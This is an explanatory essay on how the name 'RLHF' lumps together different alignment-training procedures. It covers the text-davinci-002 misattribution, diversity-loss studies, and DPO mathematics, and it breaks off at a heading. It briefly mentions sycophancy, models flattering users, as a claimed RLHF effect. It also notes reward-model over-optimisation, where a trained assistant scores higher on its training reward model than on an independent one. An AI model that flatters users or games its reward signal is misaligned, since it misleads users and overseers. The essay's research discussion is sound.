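# How one name for different alignment techniques distorts claims about whether they work

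## Alignment training and what a technique's name leaves out

Alignment training is the part of a language model's development in which its makers try to give it the behaviour they want, such as answering questions helpfully or refusing to assist with a crime. Most of the techniques have short names, and people tend to describe their effects in the form "technique X makes models do Y". A common claim of this form is that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) makes models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) repeats this claim from earlier work in a list of RLHF's faults.

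The claim that RLHF makes models more sycophantic may well be true, but nobody can test it as it stands because it does not specify the procedure. One team may pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. Another may take better and worse answers from two existing models and train on them directly. Researchers use the name RLHF for both procedures. The claim also leaves out which model was trained and which model it is being compared with. The baseline could be the same model before any training as an assistant, when it barely answered questions at all, the same model one stage earlier, or a model that went through the same procedure with different data.

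A *label* is a technique's name, such as "RLHF", regardless of which procedures it covers. A *version* is one concrete training procedure that the label covers. A *pooled claim* is a claim about a label based on the combined results of several versions. *Disaggregation* means splitting a pooled claim into separate claims about each version.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage normally starts from the checkpoint that the previous one produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model as it was then or continue training it. Developers save many checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the later training stages of the open model OLMo 2 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in some stages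 and every 200 in others. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380 checkpoints for the six open models of *K2-Horizon* (2026).

The stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific PDFs.

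Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 100 billion tokens of data aimed at skills such as mathematics and programming. For each of 7,500 problems in an existing mathematics dataset, they generated 100 similar problems with solutions in Python. A typical item in the data is one of these problems with its solution.

These stages produce the base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of how such a model behaves. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training as an assistant, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.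 However, current base models have often already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, about 6% of the tokens are instructions with responses and about 8% are written-out reasoning. Comparing a model with its base model therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of later training.

Post-training is all the training that shapes a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. One example might pair a request for a Python function with a full worked answer. Another language model wrote those answers, and the team kept the ones that passed a set of tests.

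The next step in this recipe is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For an algebra problem, for example, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a related model about fifty times smaller. No person compared the two responses, and the larger model's was marked as chosen because that model is generally better. The team then trained Olmo 3 on 200,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs directly. Other recipes first use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts, and then train the assistant to score well.

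The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. On a mathematics problem, for example, a response scores 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Ettinger and colleagues list this stage as RLVR, but about a fifth of its prompts are general chat, which a program cannot check. For those prompts, another language model grades each response from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without.

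Other developers follow this order too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained on AMD chips, lists pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This order is only a convention, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has eight stages and puts RLHF last, after three rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following and three more on tool use. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team trained five specialist copies with reinforcement learning, merged their weights and did SFT last. The smallest K2-Horizon model alternated between mathematics and coding during reinforcement learning and finished by learning from several teacher models, with no SFT at that point. "After post-training" therefore refers to different sequences of training even for two K2-Horizon models.

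### Three common labels

Strictly, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human judgements, but many people apply the term to any preference training, including DPO. Lambert observes that it has become synonymous with "multiple overlapping approaches".

"Safety training" covers any post-training meant to reduce harmful behaviour, whether or not it is a separate stage. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, it consists of roughly 90,000 prompts from safety datasets in the supervised fine-tuning data and about 12,000 in the preference data. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category. Other developers may give safety training its own stage or reward.

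"Constitutional training" starts from a constitution, a written statement of the principles or character that a developer wants a model to have. In one such technique, Constitutional AI, an AI model judges responses against a list of principles, which is why Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale class it as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). "Constitutional training" also covers training on machine-written documents about a constitution, which involves no judge or reinforcement learning.

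### What gets lumped together

A pooled claim can join unlike things in three places: the procedure, the model it started from, and the behaviour that someone measured afterwards.

The most familiar kind of lumping puts different training procedures under one name. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how language models cooperate, sorts 21 checkpoints from seven model families into "Base", "SFT" and "Aligned". In four of the families, "Aligned" means a model trained with DPO. The study notes in an appendix that the demonstrations and later training objectives differ from family to family, but its subtitle names a single cause, "post-training". Such pooling can be justified, because an effect that appears in every family cannot depend on the quirks of one recipe. However, an average across the seven could also hide a family in which the effect is absent or reversed.

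Lumping over starting models happens when one name covers the same procedure applied to models with different training histories. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs that use the same prompts, prompt order, random seed and number of updates. They differ only in the starting checkpoint, one of which had extra midtraining, and the technique's name doesn't distinguish them. The starting models differ more in Olmo 3. Its "Think" models go through RLVR after SFT and DPO, whereas its "RL-Zero" models go through RLVR straight from the base model, and a general claim about what RLVR does to models would apply to both.

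Using one name for different outcomes is harder to notice, because the outcome comes in the second half of the claim. *Rigor in AI* (2025), a paper on research standards, gives the example of "hallucination", which researchers have used for output that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, does not appear in the input, or does not appear in the training data. Suppose a model summarises a news article and adds a true fact that the article omitted. The model has hallucinated if the word means adding something absent from the input, but not if it means making a factual error, so two studies of one technique could report opposite results from identical summaries. "Sycophancy" also covers several behaviours, and "truthfulness" meant different things to the survey respondents whom Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied. Some who asked for it wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some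 wanted unpopular views.

A single sentence about a technique can lump together different procedures, starting models and behaviours. With only three of each, it covers 27 possible claims, and the experiments behind it may have tested four or five of them.

### The jingle fallacy

Psychologists named this mistake long before language models existed. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the *jingle fallacy*, the error of taking two things to be the same because they share a name, to Edward Thorndike in 1904. Truman Kelley described the converse in 1927 as the *jangle fallacy*, the error of taking one thing to be two because it has two names. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates both with examples from personality research. Two questionnaires may both be labelled measures of "orderliness"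 when one is about whether people do unexpected things and the other is about whether they can never find anything. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" may be two words for much the same trait.

In alignment research, people commit the jingle fallacy when they assume that two models have had the same training because both have had "RLHF". The jangle fallacy can arise when developers give their own names to familiar steps. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, describe their DPO stage as contrastive learning for reasoning, so a reader could miss that it uses the same algorithm as other people's preference tuning. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Under that guidance, developers can name or divide the stages differently and still earn the point if their description is clear and complete.

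Hartman (2026) argues in *Beyond redundancy* that, of the two errors, organisational psychologists have worried mostly about jangle, partly because standard statistics can show that two scales overlap but cannot easily show that one word has two meanings. According to Hanfstingl and colleagues, current reviews and meta-analyses miss both fallacies. If the same is true of reviews of alignment research, a reader cannot assume that someone has already separated the different versions of a technique.

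### Why the labels persist, and who relies on them

People have decent reasons for using broad labels, but it is a mistake to infer that techniques are the same because they share one. A label is shorter than a list of the eight stages of Rufus-Air. Outsiders also often lack the information to be more specific. The K2 Team remarks that developers rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind open-weight models, Lambert describes much of the leading research as hidden within large companies, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale find little transparency about how providers align their models. A researcher who tests a commercial chatbot may know only that its maker mentions RLHF.

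The procedures are also similar in important ways. As Lambert explains, DPO addresses the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. Both train a model on the contrast between a better response and a worse one. If an effect comes from that contrast, one might expect it under either procedure, and a claim that pools them would then be correct, but this has to be checked separately for each effect.

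Researchers rely on claims that pool different techniques under one name when they cite a technique's known fault to justify a new technique. Developers rely on these claims when they choose a training recipe, often for a model that is larger than any in the published experiments and trained on different data. Regulators face a different risk because they may have to judge a model whose training they did not see. If an official asks whether a model has had safety training, the company can truthfully say "yes" whether it mixed a few thousand refusals into the SFT data or spent months on dedicated work.

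## Checking what training a model received: the text-davinci-002 mistake

A reader can't tell whether a technique changed a model's behaviour without knowing that the model was trained with it. In 2022, many people who studied OpenAI's text-davinci-002 believed, without checking, that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, and they blamed RLHF for the model's odd habits. OpenAI had used a form of supervised fine-tuning instead.

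### Janus's post and its correction

In November 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a forum post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is a model's tendency to produce mostly the same few outputs when many others would do. Janus compared text-davinci-002, a model available through OpenAI's API, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

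When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied nearly the same way every time, saying that the question has no single answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied widely. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 put 10% to 70% on its most likely number, usually 97, 33 or 42. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense. When Janus rewrote parts of a reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence.

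These observations came from a modest number of prompts, but they described text-davinci-002 reasonably well. The error was in the words "due to RLHF". Later that month Janus posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Janus advised readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the original post said the model was trained with RLHF. Janus still thought that RLHF could also cause mode collapse, partly because of an anecdote about an OpenAI model whose stories ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt, after researchers over-optimized it against a reward model for positive sentiment.

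OpenAI described the method in its "model index for researchers", a list of its models and how it had trained them. A commenter on the correction reported that OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7, a method OpenAI called "FeedME". OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the early RLHF papers. The data company Scale AI gave the same account in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* and described text-davinci-003 as a "true" RLHF model.

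Even the index did not identify the models that had written the top-rated outputs. Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's work on these models, said that the outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies by imitation. RLHF would then have contributed indirectly to the behaviour. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so the public record does not show whether this happened.

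### Testing a model that did have RLHF

Once text-davinci-003 was available, researchers could compare the two methods. In early 2023, Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared a base model (code-davinci-002), a supervised model (text-davinci-002) and an RLHF model (text-davinci-003).

The post's main measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities just before it gives a random number. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the options, where *p* is the probability of each. A model that gives each of the 101 integers from 0 to 100 the same probability has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If one number has half the probability and the other hundred share the rest equally, the entropy is about 4.3 bits. If the model is certain of one number, the entropy is zero.

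On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97 as text-davinci-002 had. Across four prompts, two from Janus and two imitating a computer terminal, Conjecture found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only some of the tokens, so the entropy figures have wide margins of error. The researchers also retested a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made the narrator walk out early. The original davinci did much the same in six of ten attempts, though at a temperature of 0.3, which itself reduces variety.

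Conjecture also offered a theoretical reason. RLHF normally includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. If the divergence stays small, the entropy cannot change much. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The researchers admitted that their bound on entropy change might be too loose to matter in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces an opposing pressure, towards less variety, to the goal of maximising expected reward. If one joke scores 0.91 and another 0.90, the best policy for that goal is to tell the first joke every time. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it, and it needs careful tuning, so including one doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs stay varied.

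Commenters raised three objections to the comparison. The simplest was that an early version used davinci as the base model, although both newer models descended from code-davinci-002. The researchers then made code-davinci-002 their main comparison. Janus's original comparison had the same flaw, since davinci and text-davinci-002 differed in base model as well as post-training.

A second objection was that the entropy of one token may be a poor measure of the variety of whole outputs. In the wedding-party example, each word of a story could be hard to predict even though every story ended up at a wedding party. The third objection came from a user who had tried to write poetry with both models and found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002. The user found its verse relentlessly sentimental and got no usable Japanese-style poems from it. One of the researchers replied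 that the post was not meant to say the mode collapse results were wrong. They had tried to compare whole outputs with OpenAI's text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, but gave up when similar passages got very different embeddings.

The follow-up shows that collapse on a random-number prompt is a poor sign of RLHF, but it can't show that RLHF preserves variety. Its authors added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, contained an example of RLHF lowering entropy. Their suggestion that RLHF-written samples probably didn't cause text-davinci-002's collapse is even weaker, because it relies on the behaviour of text-davinci-003, a later model that cannot have written those samples.

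### How the mistake spread

The belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model started with a natural reading of OpenAI's announcement. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models and gave RLHF as the "core technique". It described the steps, from human demonstrations through a reward model to PPO, and stated that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on OpenAI's API. In a footnote to that statement, OpenAI added that the API models were "updated versions", trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe later.

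Press reports repeated the main text's account. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune its new default tool. Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that people had rated the model's responses and that the model was now the API's default. Readers then assumed that text-davinci-002 was InstructGPT and that InstructGPT on the API was the model in the paper, without checking either assumption.

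After that the claim spread mostly by repetition. Janus had discussed behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and may have taken their lack of objection as confirmation. The explanation also appealed to people because they expected reinforcement learning to reduce entropy. Their reasoning became circular, since they used RLHF to explain the model's low variety when that low variety was also what seemed to confirm the model had been through RLHF. Janus found OpenAI's footnote only on the day of the correction, ten months after the announcement.

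People still disagree about who was at fault. In a 2025 discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant argued that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied but had done little as an organisation to clear up an easy misreading. Another challenged the others to name anyone who had read the documents correctly between January and October 2022. That participant dated the model index to October, but a commenter on Janus's correction called it newly released. If October is right, the answer was already public when Janus's first post appeared.

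### Does RLHF reduce the variety of outputs?

The claim has persisted even though the example that made it popular no longer supports it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, still lists a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF". *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making outputs more varied, describes post-trained language models in general as mode-collapsed.

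*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence than text-davinci-002 for a link with RLHF. The researchers examined each stage of the process and found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but reduced the variety of outputs. This is still the natural study to cite for RLHF in the strict sense. More recent stage-by-stage studies of open models mostly cover SFT, DPO and RLVR, so they test post-training more broadly.

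One of these comes from Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They sampled ten responses per prompt from OLMo 2 7B at each stage of its training. To score variety, they gave nine of the responses to a separate base model and measured how badly it predicted the tenth, in bits per byte of text. They then multiplied the result by a measure of coherence so that gibberish would not count as variety. On general instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. About three quarters of the drop came at the SFT stage, before any preference training. On a second set of prompts, chosen to invite varied answers, the SFT stage accounted for a little under two thirds of the drop.

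Some of the drop in variety after SFT may come from the prompt formatting. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts but put the later models' prompts into a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Other research has found that chat templates themselves reduce variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared different training data under much the same recipe. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose "Think" and "Instruct" lines go through the same stages. In SFT, the Think line learned from the written-out reasoning of two teacher models, while the Instruct line's data came from a broader set of sources. The researchers generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The table gives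 the change in this variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO hardly affected variety in the Think line but reduced it considerably in the Instruct line, so a conclusion about DPO would depend on which line someone studied. Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in one line and reduced it in the other. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety even though they were trained without a KL penalty, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty is what preserves variety. However, they had also improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished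 Think model.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of data. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, so its 38% loss is what remained after it had regained some variety. The preference data also differed between the lines. Karouzos and colleagues found that both lines ended at a similar level of variety, and concluded that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell more than how much remained at the end.

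Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this account, in which human annotators prefer familiar text to novel text (a "typicality bias") and models learn to produce what annotators prefer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that fits this account, in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Typicality bias may well explain some of the loss at the preference stage, but it cannot directly explain the Think line's 62% loss, which happened before the model had seen any preference pairs. The two teachers might have passed on their own lack of variety, much as earlier models might have done to text-davinci-002, but the study of the Think line did not test that.

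The answer also depends on what counts as variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's (0.80 compared with 0.23) but less varied in meaning (0.20 compared with 0.54). These findings support the commenters who doubted that token entropy could settle the argument about text-davinci-003.

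Some lost variety is not worth keeping, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will give fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring variety among correct outputs only. The narrowing of correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, about 60% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, where no answer is correct, a model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the finished models' stories resembled each other far more.

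"Post-training usually makes a model's outputs more alike in meaning" is a fair summary of these results. Kirk and colleagues provide support for the more specific claim that RLHF makes outputs more alike, but a loss of diversity measured after SFT or DPO is not further evidence for that claim.

### A procedure for checking provenance

The check that would have caught the text-davinci-002 mistake takes perhaps an hour. It involves reading the documents most closely related to the exact model first, then those less closely related.

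1. Write down the model's full identifier and the date of the experiment. Small differences in a name matter. Scale AI's post shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", but OpenAI later released a different model under that very name, which its documentation lists as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models.

2. Look for that identifier in the developer's own record of individual models, such as a model index, model card or system card. If the page has gone, try a web archive. OpenAI's index is no longer on its site, but an archived copy survives. For an open model, check the published training scripts and data for the specific checkpoint.

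3. Read the paper and the announcement, including footnotes and appendices, for a sentence that connects the model they describe to the identifier. A paper's model and a product with the same name are the same model only if the developer says so or the weights match. Phrases such as "updated version", "based on" and "similar method" mean that they differ.

4. Identify the starting model in the same way. A comparison with the wrong base model mixes the effect of post-training with whatever else changed between the two.

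5. If the documents leave a gap, ask the developer or look for public statements by people who worked on the model. Record who said what and when. Leike's remark about the top-rated samples is evidence of this kind, and it answered a question that the index had not.

6. Use press reports, forum posts and other researchers' papers to find documents, not to replace them. Ten articles that repeat one announcement amount to one source. The model's behaviour is not a substitute either, since several kinds of training can produce the same habit.

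If the method is still unknown after these checks, the claim should be about the model, not the technique. In early November 2022, a careful author could have written that text-davinci-002 "gives unusually uniform answers" and that OpenAI had trained it "on human feedback data, by a method it has not described". Once the index was available, the author could have described the training as "supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and top-rated outputs from earlier, unidentified models". An author who suspects RLHF can say so and explain why, but should keep the suspicion out of the title. In a comparison of techniques, a model with unknown training should have its own group or be left out, because giving it the most likely label would assume part of what the comparison is meant to find out.

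## What "RLHF" can mean: the choices inside the procedure

Even when a developer's documents confirm that it trained a model with RLHF, a reader knows only part of what the developer did. Repeating the training would take answers to at least eight questions:

1. Who judges the responses?
2. What question do the judges answer?
3. Which models wrote the responses?
4. What does the training try to maximise?
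5. Does the model write fresh responses during training, or learn only from stored ones?
6. How heavily does the training penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint?
7. Which checkpoint does the training start from?
8. How much training does the model get?

Two procedures can differ on nearly all of these choices and still share the label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. Crowd workers compared responses from Anthropic's own models, and the team used reinforcement learning against a reward model, with new comparisons arriving roughly every week. The preference stage of Olmo 3's Think model had no judges and used a fixed set of responses from two outside models. People who use "RLHF" broadly would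 apply it to both.

### Judges and their instructions

The judges can be crowd workers, subject experts, a product's users or another AI model. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense by using an AI judge or a ready-made reward model.

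Even developers who use paid human judges can select them in very different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares OpenAI's InstructGPT with Anthropic's early assistant. OpenAI's researchers wanted the labellers to reproduce the researchers' preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. For Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chose them mainly for the quality of their writing, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If the two groups disagreed about whether a blunt answer is less helpful than a tactful one, the same algorithm would train two models to behave differently.

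The wording of the task can reverse the labels. Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one when the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so that a reward model could learn what to avoid. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

Judges can also answer in different formats, such as choosing between two responses or scoring each one separately. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they reduced each answer to "better" or "worse" before training the reward model. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one response, so these ratings do not form preference pairs, and developers may need an algorithm designed for single labels.

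The way preference pairs are built affects the result. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. The model averaged 60.3 across a set of benchmarks when the pairs were based on the overall scores, and 61.0 when the same number of pairs was based on the average of the separate scores.

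### Responses, checkpoints and training length

In the standard account of RLHF, people compare responses written by an SFT model, and reinforcement learning starts from that same model. Lambert advises developers to stay close to this, because different models write in different ways and comparisons of a model's own responses are more useful for training it. However, many developers use public datasets of responses from other models. DPO makes this easy because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, it does not rely on how the responses were generated.

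In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the original DPO paper, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) obtained the starting model for DPO in two ways. For summaries, they had an SFT model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's comparisons of responses from an unknown model and had no matching SFT model, so they first trained a base model to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO to the result.

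Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much this preparation matters. They took a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and applied DPO to pairs from a safety dataset, after which it gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. With PPO, the extra step made almost no difference, as the rate was 99.5% without it and 99.6% with it. A study of how much the starting checkpoint matters would therefore reach different conclusions for the two algorithms.

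Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO. In each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the model on the new pairs. After four rounds the safety rate was 99.9%, but the model was still much less helpful than the PPO model.

"Online" training can refer to fresh responses or to fresh human judgements. In ordinary PPO, the model keeps writing new responses and a fixed reward model scores them, so no further human judgements are needed. Bai and colleagues also sent each updated model back to the crowd workers and retrained the reward model on their new comparisons. They found that this improved the assistant significantly, and an experiment that held the amount of data constant supported the result.

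A reader cannot tell from an algorithm's name whether training uses new responses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, normally has the model write several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. *Humanline* (2025) describes an offline version of GRPO that replaces these new responses with a stored pair of chosen and rejected ones. Iterative DPO does use new responses, although it is not a reinforcement learning algorithm.

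The length of training matters because a reward model only approximates what people want. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant against one of them. The two reward models' scores for the assistant agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the assistant higher on average. Ivison and colleagues found that the best stopping point also depends on the test. As PPO training continued, their models' scores kept rising on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chat responses, but fell on grade-school mathematics and on a test of precise instruction following.

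### The objective and its solution

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the assistant learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives response y, π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. The training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

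The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses, and is zero if the two models have identical probabilities. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

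Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q is the best choice, substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals q.

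The rewards themselves come from comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until it gives high probabilities to the judges' choices.

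DPO combines the two formulas. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(q(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(q(b)/π₀(b))

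Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, π, in place of q. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response d, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − β log(π(d)/π₀(d)) )

DPO's loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Computing the loss takes four probabilities, one for each response under each model. The developer doesn't have to train a separate reward model or generate new responses, so DPO takes much less compute than PPO.

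### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is the least likely. With β = 1, the weights in the formula are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. They add up to 2.793, and dividing by this total gives the best response a probability of about 0.53.

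Another way to use the same rewards is best-of-two sampling, in which the model writes two responses and the developer keeps the one with the higher reward. Both attempts miss the best response with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the developer keeps the best response 36% of the time. A model that learned to imitate the kept responses would end up with the same probabilities. A stricter developer might keep only responses with the top reward and train the model to imitate those, which would raise the probability of the best response to 1.

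| Procedure | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Best of two | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Imitating only the top-rated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Imitating only the top-rated response gives the highest average reward, but it removes all variety and scores lower on the RLHF objective with β = 1 than leaving the model alone. Best-of-two scores close to the optimum on that objective while producing the top-rated response much less often.

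All of these procedures can be called RLHF. Lambert counts rejection sampling among the optimisation stages of RLHF. In rejection sampling, a developer scores a model's responses and fine-tunes the model on the best ones, which covers both kinds of imitation in the example. Lambert lists best-of-N sampling only as a related technique when no further training follows. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 partly to imitate top-rated responses, and many people assumed it was an RLHF model.

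The optimum itself depends heavily on β. In the example, the best response has a probability of 0.80 when β = 0.5 but only 0.26 when β = 5. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, and at 0.05 the best response in the example would have a probability of almost exactly 1. Two teams could therefore use the same judges, data and algorithm, yet one could train a model that hardly differs from its reference and the other a model that nearly always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

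### When RLHF and DPO have the same optimum

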